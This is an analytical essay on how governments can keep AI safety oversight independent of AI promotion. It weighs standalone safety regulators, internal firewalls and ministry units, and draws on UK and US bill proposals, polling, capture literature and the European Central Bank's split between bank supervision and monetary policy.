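# Keeping AI Safety Oversight Independent of AI Promotion: Institutional Designs and Their Record

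## Two government jobs and the ways to divide them

Governments do two jobs in artificial intelligence (AI). One is promotion, meaning work to speed up AI development, investment or adoption. Governments do this by paying for research and computing centres, backing domestic companies, courting foreign investors, and buying AI systems for hospitals and armies. The other job is oversight, meaning work to test AI systems and to set and enforce safety rules for them.

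Promoting AI and overseeing its safety are compatible much of the time. Hospitals are slow to buy software they cannot trust, so a credible safety test can help sell a product. The two jobs conflict when safety takes time or money and someone in government has to choose which job comes first.

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body to which companies would submit their most advanced models up to thirty days before release. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* says the body would test for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities, and that testing would be voluntary at first and later a condition of doing business in the country. Suppose a government runs such a review and has also put public money into a national champion, a domestic developer it hopes can compete with foreign rivals. On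 day 25 of the review, the testers find that the champion's new model, with some coaxing, gives a novice usable help with a dangerous laboratory procedure. They want six more weeks to find out whether the safeguards can stop this.

An official responsible for promotion will notice that a foreign competitor is about to release a model, that the champion's investors are counting on the release date, and that the state's stake loses value with every week of delay. An official responsible for oversight will notice a possible harm that nobody could undo. Both have read the same test report and may be honest, but they disagree about who should bear the risk of what remains unknown. If one person holds both jobs, that person settles the matter privately, and outsiders never learn that there was a conflict.

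### Three sources of pressure

Regulatory capture is the process by which a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a broader definition from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, which covers special interests that affect "state intervention in any of its forms". By that definition, companies can capture a grant programme as well as a regulator. *Law Proofing the Future* also lists the conditions that make capture more likely: fast innovation, an industry that knows far more than its regulator, and resources concentrated in a few firms. AI meets all three. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that companies currently decide whether outside evaluators can see their unreleased models, and that they grant access under non-disclosure agreements, one release at a time. Most of the people able to test such models work in the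 private sector. An overseer in that position can come to share the companies' outlook without anyone bribing or threatening it.

Ministers are a separate source of pressure. A minister may want the champion's model released before an election or a trade summit, even if the company has not lobbied for it. The OECD's *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016), which draws on a survey of 48 regulators in 26 countries, identifies instructions, nominations and budgets as the means by which a government can put pressure on a regulator.

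An overseer's other tasks can distort its judgment even without outside pressure. Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, argued that agencies with several goals systematically underperform on those that are hard to measure and conflict with easily measured ones. The results of promoting AI, such as investments, data centres and users, are easier to count than the accidents that oversight prevents. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* reports that some programmes require the same staff to support and restrain the same target at once, and that staff in such agencies are less sure how their work connects to the organisation's goals. It also warns that the usual remedy, separating the missions inside the organisation, can lead to neglect of one goal or to poor coordination.

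A rule that protects an overseer from one of these pressures seldom protects it from the others. Metzger (2011), in *Designing Agency Independence*, argued that the right structure depends on what the agency is to be independent from. If the overseer depends on a government grant, a displeased minister can cut its funding. A levy on AI companies can remove that threat, but it makes the overseer's income depend on the industry. The levy may not remove the threat if the government sets the fee, as it does, within a legal ceiling, for most of the fee-funded regulators that the OECD surveyed. Many countries also bar the heads of regulators from working in the industry for two or three years after they leave. This reduces companies' influence over them, but it also discourages industry experts from taking the job and favours career civil servants, who may hope to return to a ministry and so listen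 more closely to ministers.

One pressure can also be applied through another. A company that fails to sway the regulator can go to the minister, and the OECD considers this route more troublesome than open lobbying because the regulator's defence then depends on how well the law shields it from the government. Fixed terms for the regulator's leaders would help here, but they would not address the company's control over information or a statute that tells the regulator to make the industry grow. Barkow's *Insulating Agencies* (2010) accordingly treats one-sided lobbying as a separate problem, for which the legal literature on independent agencies had overlooked several of the most useful protections.

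### Five designs, from least to most separate

How far a design separates the two jobs depends on the answers to four questions: who appoints the overseer's head, who funds the overseer, who can give it orders, and who can abolish the arrangement. British official guidance is unusually explicit about these matters. The Cabinet Office's *Classification Of Public Bodies* sorts public bodies by how much freedom from ministers each needs for its work. The answers below draw on that guidance, though names and details differ in other countries.

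| Design | Who appoints the head | Who funds it | Who can give orders | Who can abolish it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One team doing both jobs | Minister or senior officials | The ministry | Minister, through a single chain of command | Minister, by reassigning the staff |
| Separate units in one ministry | Minister or senior officials, one head for each unit | The ministry, which divides the money between the units | Minister, through two chains that meet at the top | Minister, by reorganising the ministry |
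| Unit with a firewall or an oversight board | Minister or senior officials, who usually choose the board too | The ministry | Minister, within the limits of the firewall rules | Minister, unless a statute fixes the arrangement |
| Agency under a ministry | Minister | The ministry, through its own budget | Minister on policy and objectives; chief executive on daily work | Ministers, with consent from the centre of government |
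| Standalone regulator | Minister or president, often after a parliamentary hearing or vote | The legislature, a levy on industry, or both | Ministers on broad strategy; nobody on single cases, if the statute says so | The legislature, by changing the statute |

Splitting one team into two units gives each job its own advocates. In the release-date example, the minister would receive a memo from each unit and would know that the officials disagree. But the minister still makes the decision, and may also have announced the investment.

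A firewall, or functional separation, goes further by giving the two tasks separate staff, reporting lines, meetings and information rules. The rules might bar investment officials from seeing test results before the overseers have reached a view, or from attending the meeting where they reach it. An oversight board adds outsiders who review the unit's work. The closest British counterpart is the expert committee, a group of external specialists inside a ministry. The ministry pays for the committee and supplies its secretariat, but the advice is supposed to be free of political control. The weakness is that whoever wrote the rules can change them unless they are fixed in law.

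Agencies are less separate from their ministries than they look, at least in Britain. According to *Executive Agencies*, the Cabinet Office's guide for ministries, an agency is created by administrative action and remains legally part of its ministry. Its staff are the ministry's civil servants, and its chief executive answers directly to the minister, who approves its corporate plan. To close an agency, the minister needs approval from the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, and must then tell Parliament in a written statement. Moving some of its functions back into the ministry needs only the minister's approval. It is therefore easier to remove functions from an agency than to close it, which matters for a safety body whose most inconvenient function may be a small part of its work.

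A standalone regulator is a body that a statute creates outside any ministry, with its own leadership, budget and powers. Some are more independent of ministers than others. The British government's guidance page *Public bodies* describes "non-departmental public bodies", such as the Health and Safety Executive, which work within a strategic framework that ministers set, and "non-ministerial departments", such as the energy regulator Ofgem, which have no minister of their own and usually have their own budget line from Parliament. Ministers normally choose the chair and the outside board members of both kinds.

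The best-known AI overseers are towards the less separate end. The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission's digital policy department, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) belongs to the science and technology ministry, and the US Commerce Department houses a model-testing unit, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, previously called CAISI). Few governments have created new bodies at the other end. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 144 bodies with a role in governing AI, of which only nine were dedicated AI regulators and four in five existed before they received their AI mandate. Governments therefore usually choose which existing body should take on AI, and that body keeps its other tasks.

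### The ingredients of independence

A body's place in the table shows its legal form, which can be a poor guide to how independent it is. The OECD points out that a regulator inside a ministry may be more independent than a separate one. Political scientists therefore distinguish formal independence, which is legal protection from political direction, from actual independence, which is freedom from political and industry pressure in daily decisions. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, set two conditions for actual independence. The body must form its own view of what to do, and it must be able to act on that view without outside restriction. An overseer that always agrees with the minister because it has absorbed the minister's outlook does not meet the first condition, even if nobody has ever given it an order.

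Six ingredients do most of the work: appointment and dismissal, budget, staffing, the power to publish, legal powers, and mandate.

On appointment and dismissal, Gilardi and Maggetti ask how long the head's term lasts, whether one minister alone makes the choice, whether the term is renewable, and on what grounds the head can be dismissed. The OECD adds that the decisive step is often drawing up the list of candidates, which happens out of public view before the formal appointment. US law now offers less protection against dismissal than it did. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not restrict the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection and competition regulator. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the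 president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions at will, though the Court upheld the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors on the same day. Congress can still require Senate consent to nominees, or a quorum or supermajority vote before a commission acts, though these requirements slow the process somewhat. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who has proposed a five-member AI commission for the United States, suggests in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026) that the president might publicly promise to dismiss its members only for cause, but no court could enforce that promise.

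The OECD found that the source of a regulator's budget matters less than how governments set and release it. A yearly grant gives a minister or parliament a chance every year to punish an unwelcome decision, while a multi-year grant does not. Company funding raises a different concern, which the Council on Foreign Relations illustrates with the credit-rating agencies that took fees from the issuers they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. The Council would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but keep their money away from whoever defines "safe".

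Staffing covers who hires, what the body can pay, and where staff go when they leave. A safety body that cannot recruit people able to test an advanced model will rely on the company's account of it. Some movement of staff between regulators and industry is therefore useful, and the OECD does not recommend stopping it for junior staff.

The power to publish matters most to an overseer that cannot block anything. If the testers in the release-date example can publish their findings, the minister can still overrule them, but only publicly. Some regulators in the OECD's survey have used publicity this way against companies that were privately lobbying ministers. Since some findings about dangerous capabilities will be secret, Sunstein proposes that the new commission issue its first report on risks in classified and unclassified versions.

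Legal powers separate a regulator from an adviser. They include making rules, demanding information, investigating, and imposing penalties, and it also matters who can overturn the regulator's decisions. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) grades independence and authority together, from bodies with neither up to bodies with guaranteed independence, rule-making power and direct enforcement. A single grade is convenient, but it blurs the difference between the two, and an AI safety institute could be fully independent and still have no say over the release of an AI system. Van Langen, Prieto and Danitz, who mapped the governance of 149 economic regulators in 42 countries, treat independence and scope of action as separate dimensions, which seems the better practice for AI. Of the twenty jurisdictions in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power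 Jurisdictions*, eleven have an AI safety institute or something like it, and none of those bodies has a named duty to monitor breaches of the country's AI prohibitions.

The mandate is the purpose that the law gives the body. Of the ingredients, it most directly affects the pressure from competing tasks. A safety-only mandate names safety and includes no duty to promote the industry. A growth duty obliges a regulator to consider or advance economic growth or competitiveness when it regulates. Milder instructions fall between the two, such as Sunstein's suggestion that an AI commission generally weigh costs and benefits when it makes rules.

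People disagree about how to combine these ingredients. Some reformers want a standalone regulator with a safety-only mandate. Others would keep both jobs in one body but separate the functions within it. A third group would leave oversight close to the ministry that promotes AI, where the minister listens to the testers, and a fourth would make regulators independent of ministers but give them a growth duty. Much of the disagreement is factual. It concerns whether oversight is weaker when the same body also promotes AI, whether independence in law produces independence in practice, and how well a unit with no legal protection survives a change in political mood. The groups also disagree about whether distance from government deprives an overseer of the access, expertise and influence it needs, and whether a growth duty weakens a safety regulator or only makes it consider the downsides of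 its own caution.

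## The case for a standalone regulator with only a safety mandate

Reformers who want a standalone regulator argue that when one organisation has two conflicting jobs, outside pressure can determine which it puts first. In *Agency Hygiene*, Bagley (2010) gave the example of the US Department of the Interior, where some agencies had to both promote development and protect the environment. Industry pressure could easily lead them to put the task it favoured first. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the Obama administration split the department's offshore-drilling agency into three, each with a single mission.

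A regulator responsible only for safety has no competing goal to weigh against it. Suppose such a regulator ran the thirty-day review of the national champion's model, and its testers asked on day 25 for six more weeks. The regulator's head could not justify an early release by citing the interests of the champion's investors, because those interests fall outside the regulator's mandate. A minister who thought the investors mattered more would have to overrule the regulator in public or ask the legislature to change the law.

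Another argument for a standalone regulator is that it would be harder to close or repurpose than a unit inside a ministry, such as AISI. Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer, warned in the UK Parliament that a future government could "decide overnight to repurpose" AISI "or even shut it down altogether" (Hansard, 2026). If a statute creates the body, ministers have to go back to Parliament, where opponents can see what is happening. Some American evidence suggests that this sort of protection works. Barkow cites the political scientist David Lewis, who found that agencies insulated from the president last longer than others. But legislators may insulate the agencies they already care most about, so insulation may not be the only reason those agencies last longer.

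### What the proposals would create

Legislators in several countries have proposed similar regulators, and the European Parliament proposed one for the whole EU in 2023. Most of these proposals lack either a safety-only mandate or protection from ministers.

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced the best-known British proposal, the *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill*, in November 2023. Clause 1 would oblige the Secretary of State, the minister in charge, to create an AI Authority by regulations. The Bill has no clause on who appoints the Authority's head, how long the head serves or who funds the work. The Authority would mainly oversee other bodies. It would check that existing regulators take account of AI and do so consistently, look for gaps between them, monitor risks across the economy, and accredit independent auditors. Companies would have to appoint an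 AI officer and let the auditors in, and those that train AI would have to give the Authority a record of the third-party data they had used. Ministers could back these duties with offences and fines. But the Bill gives the Authority no power to test models itself or to stop a release. Holmes told peers in the Bill's second-reading debate that he was not proposing a "do-it-all, huge, cumbersome regulator".

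The Authority's mandate would also include some promotion of AI, though the Bill lists safety first among its principles. The Authority would have to assess how far the regulatory framework supports innovation, and it would support trial schemes "to help AI innovators get new technologies to market". The Bill would also require it to have regard to the principle that burdens on business should be proportionate, including whether a burden "enhances UK international competitiveness".

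The Bill also gives the Authority less protection against repurposing than one might expect a statutory body to have. The Secretary of State could rewrite the Authority's functions, or dissolve it, by regulations. Both Houses of Parliament would have to approve the regulations, so the change would be public, but it would not need a new Act. Parliament very rarely rejects regulations and cannot normally amend them. The Authority would therefore be little more secure than an agency inside a ministry.

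Hansard's *Third Reading* (2024) records that the Lords gave the Bill its third reading, the last stage in that House, on 10 May 2024. A general election then ended its progress. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill 2024-26* (2025), Holmes reintroduced it on 4 March 2025, and it got no further than first reading, which is a formality. Bills of this kind lapse with the parliamentary session, and a new session opened in May 2026. The following month, Holmes asked the government in the Lords for its own bill.

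Tarassenko's proposal is narrower and closer to a safety-only mandate. It would make AISI an independent statutory body that tests advanced AI systems before and after release and advises the government and Parliament. None of the functions that Tarassenko described to the Lords involves helping the industry. The proposal would protect the testers from closure but leave release decisions to politicians. If AISI concluded that a system was too dangerous to use, ministers would have to impose the ban, if necessary with "Henry VIII powers", which let them amend Acts of Parliament without passing another one. Tarassenko did not tell peers who would appoint the institute's head or whether companies would have to give it access. The bill failed in the ballot that decides which members' bills get debating time.

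Other proposals go further. PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill* calls for a statutory AISI with regulatory powers over the most advanced systems, and a public petition of May 2025 asked that AISI be able to block dangerous models before release (Parallel Parliament's *Establish the AI Security Institute as a statutory body*, 2025). Ministers have not taken this up. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the government replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute*, 2025). A year later, the government was still responding to peers by pointing to a bill on regulation for growth and praising AISI's work (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

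In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, outlined the American proposal that would give a regulator the strongest powers. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), a copy in an archive of AI laws, describes an "independent oversight body" that would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models and of systems for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To keep a licence, a developer would have to test models before deployment, manage risks, govern its data and report incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules. It would have no duty under the framework to help the industry grow. Its remit extends beyond safety in the narrow sense to privacy, civil rights and reports on employment, but these tasks all involve harm or measuring it, so they conflict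 with safety much less than promotion would.

The framework does not specify how the body's leaders would be appointed or removed, or who would fund it. *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (Inside Privacy, 2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of that year. The testing bill that the two senators introduced in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, kept the powers but dropped the separate body. It put a compulsory evaluation programme inside the Department of Energy, which also builds supercomputers for AI research. Sunstein's proposed commission would be separate, but its mandate would not be limited to safety, because it would have to weigh costs and benefits.

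The purest safety mandate is in the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft by the British campaign group ControlAI. The bill's purpose clause begins with preventing the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within the United Kingdom. It is easier to leave growth out of the mandate when the aim is prohibition, whereas a regulator that licenses a product people want will regularly have to consider the product's benefits.

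In Canada, the dispute was over whether the overseer would be separate at all. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in 2022 as part of Bill C-27, would have let the industry minister designate a senior official of the minister's own department as AI and Data Commissioner. The commissioner would have helped the minister enforce the law, using whatever powers the minister chose to delegate. Critics objected that the same minister was also responsible for promoting the Canadian AI industry. The government answered that policy and enforcement needed to work closely together while the field was young. The bill died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025, so the arrangement was never tested.

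One variant would make the examiners independent instead of the agency. AI companies currently either test their own models or choose the firms that do. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, fund them through an industry fee, and assign them to companies. Auditors could not then win business by being lenient, because companies would no longer choose them. The proposal relies on private auditors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Trump v. Slaughter*, have made it harder for US agencies to be independent.

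But the clearinghouse would be a federal body, and a president who can direct it could influence which auditors it accredits. The fee is also opt-in, so a company that expects a bad result has a reason to stay out unless customers, insurers or a later law make participation worthwhile. Public-company audits, one of the memo's models, are mandatory.

### What the public has told pollsters

Supporters of a standalone regulator often cite public opinion. In December 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British data and AI research institute, published a nationally representative UK poll. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reports that 89% supported "an independent regulator for AI, equipped with enforcement powers". Hersey (2025), a journalist at the news service MLex, noted that the results appeared a day after the technology minister effectively ruled out a general AI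 bill for the foreseeable future.

The figure is good evidence that people want somebody outside the companies to have power over them, but weaker evidence that they want this design. The wording combines independence with enforcement, so a respondent who cared only about enforcement would have said yes. Hersey's summary also presents the alternative as letting companies regulate themselves, which few people would choose. Someone who rejects that could still prefer a well-run unit in a ministry to a standalone regulator.

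An earlier and larger survey has a similar problem. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reported on a survey of 3,513 UK residents, conducted with the Alan Turing Institute. In it, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023. According to Computer Weekly's *UK public expresses strong support for AI regulation*, nearly nine in ten thought it important that the government or regulators could halt a product that posed a risk of serious harm. More than 75% wanted "government or independent regulators" to oversee safety rather than private companies alone. Because that answer combines the government and independent regulators, it cannot show which of them people trust more.

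Support also looks weaker when a question mentions competition. In the Lords debate of June 2026, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, cited the 89% alongside a finding that 48% reject lighter rules as a way to keep pace with other countries. The gap is large, but the questions are different, so it doesn't measure how many people would change their minds.

The same public unease can also support a different policy. *UK think tank calls for better-resourced regulators not new legislation for AI* (Hersey, 2025) describes a poll by Ipsos and the Tony Blair Institute in which 39% saw AI as a risk to the economy. The institute concluded that Britain should strengthen its existing regulators and avoid an all-encompassing AI bill.

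### Why independence from ministers may not stop industry

A legislature that created this regulator would still have to protect it from the influence of AI companies. American lawyers have usually defined an independent agency by three features: the president can dismiss its leaders only for cause, it has several heads instead of one, and it need not send its rules to the White House for cost-benefit review. Barkow argued that all three mainly protect an agency from the president, whereas legislators often create independent agencies because they fear industry influence.

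Industry can influence a regulator in several ways. Companies can afford to watch an agency closely and challenge every decision that hurts them, and officials who dislike lawsuits learn to accommodate the companies. Companies also give money to the politicians who oversee the agency. Arthur Levitt, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial-markets regulator, from 1993 to 2001, described constant threats from Congress to cut the agency's budget if it regulated aggressively. Protecting officials from dismissal does little to counter either tactic, their hopes of a job in the industry, or their reliance on companies for information.

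Barkow thought this protection was weaker than it looked, even against presidents. Officials with legal protection usually resigned when a president asked them to. The average appointee left after about two years, which gave the president a vacancy to fill. Appointees from the president's party generally wanted to support the president's programme. Dismissing an official without protection was already politically damaging, so legal protection made less difference than lawyers assumed.

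The White House review of rules has more practical effect. In one study, Congress's audit office found that the reviewers' comments led to significant changes in eight of twelve rules. Exempting a safety regulator from review would therefore give it real freedom, but it would lose a second opinion from people who are good at economics.

Barkow's remedy was a set of "equalizing factors" meant to offset the advantages of a well-organised industry over a scattered public. A review of the article on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend each other's work, describes them. The agency can send its budget request straight to Congress, bypassing the White House budget office. The law can require its leaders to have relevant expertise and bar them from later working for the companies they regulated. Congress can divide authority among several federal agencies, or share it with the states,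 so a company that wins over one enforcer still has to deal with the rest. The agency can publish information that helps it find political allies, and public advocacy groups can have a formal role inside it. Metzger, reviewing the same article, also mentions the right to testify to Congress and to use the agency's own lawyers in court.

Some AI proposals do much better against this list than others. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework includes conflict-of-interest rules and a public database of models and incidents, and it suggests that state attorneys general share enforcement power. Holmes's Bill would require the Authority to consult the public, but it has no rules on the leaders' expertise or later employment and no protected funding.

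Barkow's main evidence is a comparison of two American agencies. Congress created the Consumer Product Safety Commission after a national inquiry reported in 1970 that household products were injuring 20 million Americans a year and killing 30,000. The inquiry had asked for an independent agency, and the commission got the traditional protections. Barkow treats it as a vivid example of how little those protections achieve, and Bagley calls it "hapless" and captured. Congress had just created the second agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, when Barkow was writing in 2010. It had several of the additional devices, and the Jotwell reviewer hoped it would do better.

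Both halves of the comparison call for caution. The Regulatory Review's *Independent Regulation of Consumer Product Safety* (2026) defends the commission as an excellent example of why independent agencies exist. Bagley, who accepts that the commission is captured, warns that capture is hard to distinguish from a lack of money, legal powers or competence. Congress's auditors had blamed the commission's weak oversight of imports on competing priorities and limited resources. But an industry can also capture a regulator by persuading Congress to keep it underfunded.

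In February 2025 an acting director chosen by the president told the staff of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to stop nearly all work and declined the bureau's next transfer of money from the Federal Reserve. The bureau's secure funding did not help because the person entitled to request the money chose not to. Bagley had conceded in 2010 that a watchdog for regulatory capture could not be expected to overcome an administration's "profound aversion to its mission". Barkow's devices make it harder for an industry to win over a regulator whose leaders want to do the job, but a government can still appoint leaders who do not.

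Others have looked for substitutes now that US law offers regulators less protection from dismissal. *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, suggests that Congress write more specific mandates, require more disclosure, and fix some rules for a set period so that nobody can change them under pressure. Disclosure would suit AI well, but fixed rules would be riskier because the models and the methods for testing them can change a good deal within a year. Carrigan and Poole (2015) give a reason not to expect too much from legal drafting, since how easily a regulator's staff can move to other jobs and whether other politicians can block a change may matter more in practice than rules on dismissal or funding.

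### Would one industry capture its own regulator?

Some critics think a standalone regulator would make capture more likely. Barkow quotes Sunstein and fellow legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who wrote that an independent agency "is highly likely to fall victim to factional capture". An older literature describes commissions that began vigorously and ended up dependent on the industries they regulated. Bagley proposed a government body to investigate capture throughout the federal bureaucracy, and argued that no interest group could easily dominate it because the agencies it monitored regulated thousands of different companies. By that reasoning, a regulator of advanced AI would be easier to dominate, because it would deal with the same few developers every week. Its staff would also have few other places to use their skills.

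Yet Bagley also argued that agencies with narrow tasks resist pressure better than agencies with conflicting ones. The two claims are compatible because an agency can have a single task and still regulate many industries. A safety regulator for advanced AI would have one task, which would help it resist pressure, but it would also oversee only one industry, which would make it easier for that industry to dominate. Holmes's Authority would be harder for any one group to dominate because it would cover every business that develops or uses AI, but it would also have to consider innovation and competitiveness.

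Keeping oversight in a ministry would not necessarily prevent capture, since companies lobby ministers too. Barkow cites Bagley and the legal scholar Richard Revesz, who questioned the equivalent American argument that White House review is needed to correct captured agencies. They found it implausible that agencies would often be captured but the White House never would be.

The mainstream British alternative is to spread the work among existing regulators. Lord Markham, a Conservative, told the Lords that no single AI regulator could act in fields as different as health, defence and the media. That is a good argument against a body that would supervise every use of AI, but a weaker one against a regulator for the few companies that build the most capable models. A medicines regulator has no particular reason to examine what a general-purpose model can do before anyone has put it into a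 medical product. Lord Watson of Invergowrie, a Labour peer, said in the same debate that some of the serious risks arise when a company develops a model, and that regulation at the point of use comes too late for them.

AI companies have some powerful opponents, which might help a safety regulator, but the publishers among them lobby about copyright. In the Lords debate, Lord Black of Brentwood, deputy chairman of the Telegraph newspaper group, attacked the technology companies for taking publishers' work. On safety questions, such as whether a model gives a novice too much help in a laboratory, the companies will usually face academics and small campaign groups. Pressure on a safety regulator would therefore probably come mostly from one side, which is the situation Barkow's article addresses. The article says that different designs may suit agencies that face powerful interests on opposing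 sides.

Strict rules could also be a form of capture. Lord Young of Acton, a Conservative, warned the Lords that red tape favours established companies, which can afford compliance departments, over new ones. The American Enterprise Institute is similarly suspicious of licences that restrict market entry. Licensing only the most capable models would reduce the danger, because few newcomers can build one. A regulator with only a safety mandate might still be slow to notice this kind of capture, because its statute would not require it to consider how many companies were in the industry.

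### Would a safety-only regulator be too cautious?

Regulators are blamed more for the harm they allow than for the benefits they delay, and a safety-only mandate makes this imbalance worse because it removes any duty to count what the public loses by waiting. If a regulator clears a model that later helps somebody make a pathogen, its head will face a public inquiry. But nobody will ask the head to explain a six-week delay to a model that would have sped up medical research, and the patients who lose out will probably never know. Economists have long made the same complaint about the approval of new drugs.

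Bagley considered a version of this objection to his own single-purpose body. A body that exists to find capture might find it everywhere, and agencies might then avoid ordinary, useful contact with companies. He thought this fear "unduly pessimistic" because specialists in a problem should be good at recognising when it is absent. That seems hasty, since specialists may know that a risk is small and still refuse to accept it because they would be blamed if something went wrong.

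The Consumer Product Safety Commission is better evidence against the objection. It has a safety mission and its own statute, yet its best-known academic critics accuse it of doing too little. An organised industry and a small budget can evidently outweigh the incentive to be cautious. But the commission mostly acts on products already on sale, so a product stays on sale if the commission does nothing. Where a company needs a licence first, as with a new drug, inaction keeps the product off the market. Overcaution is therefore a serious objection to the Blumenthal–Hawley licence, but it hardly applies to a statutory AISI that could only test and advise.

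A legislature that wants licensing can limit the problem without giving the regulator a second mission. It can set a deadline after which the company may release the model unless the regulator has given written reasons for refusal. The testers on day 25 still wouldn't know what the next six weeks of work would find, but they would have to say what they suspect and how bad it could be. The legislature could also have another body weigh the benefits. White House review does this for many American rules, and its defenders, including Sunstein, credit it with restraining "draconian responses to sensationalist anecdotes". The review took about a month on average in 2009, which is tolerable for a rule meant to last for years but long for a decision about a single model.

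Supporters of the safety-only mandate would rather have a minister weigh the danger against the benefits and sign the decision. The regulator would report the danger without softening it, and voters would know who made the choice. Most of that advantage disappears if the law lets the minister keep the regulator's finding secret.

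## The case for separating functions inside one body, and the record of central banks

A standalone regulator needs its own experts and sources of information. Supporters of functional separation consider this wasteful, because promotion and oversight require much of the same knowledge. An official who chooses AI systems for hospitals needs to know how those systems fail, and a tester needs to know what companies plan to build next. Few people can test an advanced model, so a government that divides them between two organisations may leave both short of staff. One body can employ them all, and a firewall can stop the officials who promote AI from influencing the testers' conclusions.

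Supporters also argue that moving oversight to another organisation does not end the conflict between oversight and promotion. Someone still has to settle it, and two organisations may do that badly. The longest record comes from central banks, many of which both set interest rates and supervise commercial banks. Higher rates restrain inflation but can push a weak bank towards failure. A central bank with both tasks might therefore protect banks by keeping rates too low, or supervise them too gently when rates are high.

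Goodhart and Schoenmaker (1993), in *Institutional Separation Between Supervisory and Monetary Agencies*, found that about half the countries they reviewed combined monetary policy and bank supervision in one institution. They suggested that a serious conflict between the two tasks may need a single authority to resolve it efficiently. In one Danish case, the central bank lent to a struggling bank, and the separate supervisor then closed that bank, apparently without consulting the central bank. They also doubted that a separate supervisor would be freer, because supervisors outside the central bank were usually under closer political control.

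### How the European Central Bank separates its tasks

The European Central Bank (ECB) already set interest rates for the euro area when a 2013 regulation also made it the supervisor of the area's banks. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2012)511* (2013) reproduces the regulation's preamble, which gives the ECB's expertise in the economy and financial stability as a reason for choosing it. The preamble also calls for supervision "unfettered by other, non-prudential considerations", which are concerns other than the soundness of banks and the financial system.

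The main rules are in Article 25 of Regulation 1024/2013, which is reprinted in the ECB's *Legal Framework for Banking Supervision Volume 1*. When the ECB supervises banks, it may pursue only the regulation's objectives. Its supervision may not interfere with monetary policy (the setting of interest rates) or depend on it. This resembles a safety-only mandate for one half of an organisation, although the preamble softens it a little by asking supervisors to consider the supply of credit to the economy.

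The ECB added detailed rules on staff and information in Decision ECB/2014/39 (EUR-Lex, 2014). Supervisory staff work separately from monetary policy staff. They report to the Chair and Vice-Chair of a Supervisory Board on the substance of their work, and on staffing and administration to the Executive Board, the six people who run the ECB from day to day.

The Supervisory Board consists of the Chair, the Vice-Chair, four ECB representatives and one representative of each participating country's bank supervisor. The four ECB representatives may not do work directly related to monetary policy, and the Chair may not belong to the Governing Council, which sets interest rates. The ECB proposes a candidate for Chair, and the European Parliament must approve the candidate before the member governments make the appointment. Removing the Chair requires the same three institutions and is allowed only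 for serious misconduct or if the Chair no longer meets the conditions for the job. The Chair serves a single five-year term, so cannot win reappointment by pleasing any of them.

The Supervisory Board drafts supervisory decisions and sends them to the Governing Council. Under the non-objection procedure, a draft takes effect unless the Council objects within a set period of at most ten working days, or 48 hours in an emergency. If the Council objects, it must give its reasons in writing and state any monetary policy concerns. The Council therefore can't block a draft by leaving it off the agenda, as it could if every draft needed its approval.

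According to the ECB's *Legal Framework for Banking Supervision Volume 2*, a national supervisor that disagrees with an objection can take it to a mediation panel, which acts only on such a request. Each participating country chooses one panel member from the Governing Council or the Supervisory Board, so some members may come from the body that made the objection. The panel decides by simple majority.

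The information rules become stricter as the material becomes more sensitive:

| Information | What the other side needs in order to get it |
|---|---|
| Combined figures that reveal neither individual banks nor pending decisions | A request that shows a need to know |
| Banks' regulatory returns with the names removed | A request that shows a need to know |
| Returns that identify banks, and other raw data | A need to know and the Executive Board's approval |
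| Assessments and policy recommendations | A need to know and the Executive Board's express authorisation |
| Information relevant to the other side's work in an emergency | Nothing; the side that holds it must share it without delay |

The side that receives the information must analyse it independently and for its own purposes. For example, an interest-rate economist may learn that several banks are short of capital, but would normally need special permission to see what the supervisors plan to do about it.

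The ECB must also show the cost of supervision separately in its budget, and the annual fee it charges banks may not exceed that cost. It must report to the European Parliament and the member governments on how it has kept supervision separate from monetary policy.

### Where the two lines meet

The two chains of command meet in the Governing Council, which consists of the Executive Board and the heads of the euro area's national central banks. The Council sets interest rates and considers supervisory decisions in separate meetings with separate agendas. But a member who learns in a supervisory meeting that a large bank is in trouble will still know it when the Council discusses interest rates. Lawmakers had limited room to avoid this because the EU treaties name the Governing Council and the Executive Board as the ECB's decision-making bodies, so an ordinary regulation could not give the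 Supervisory Board the final word.

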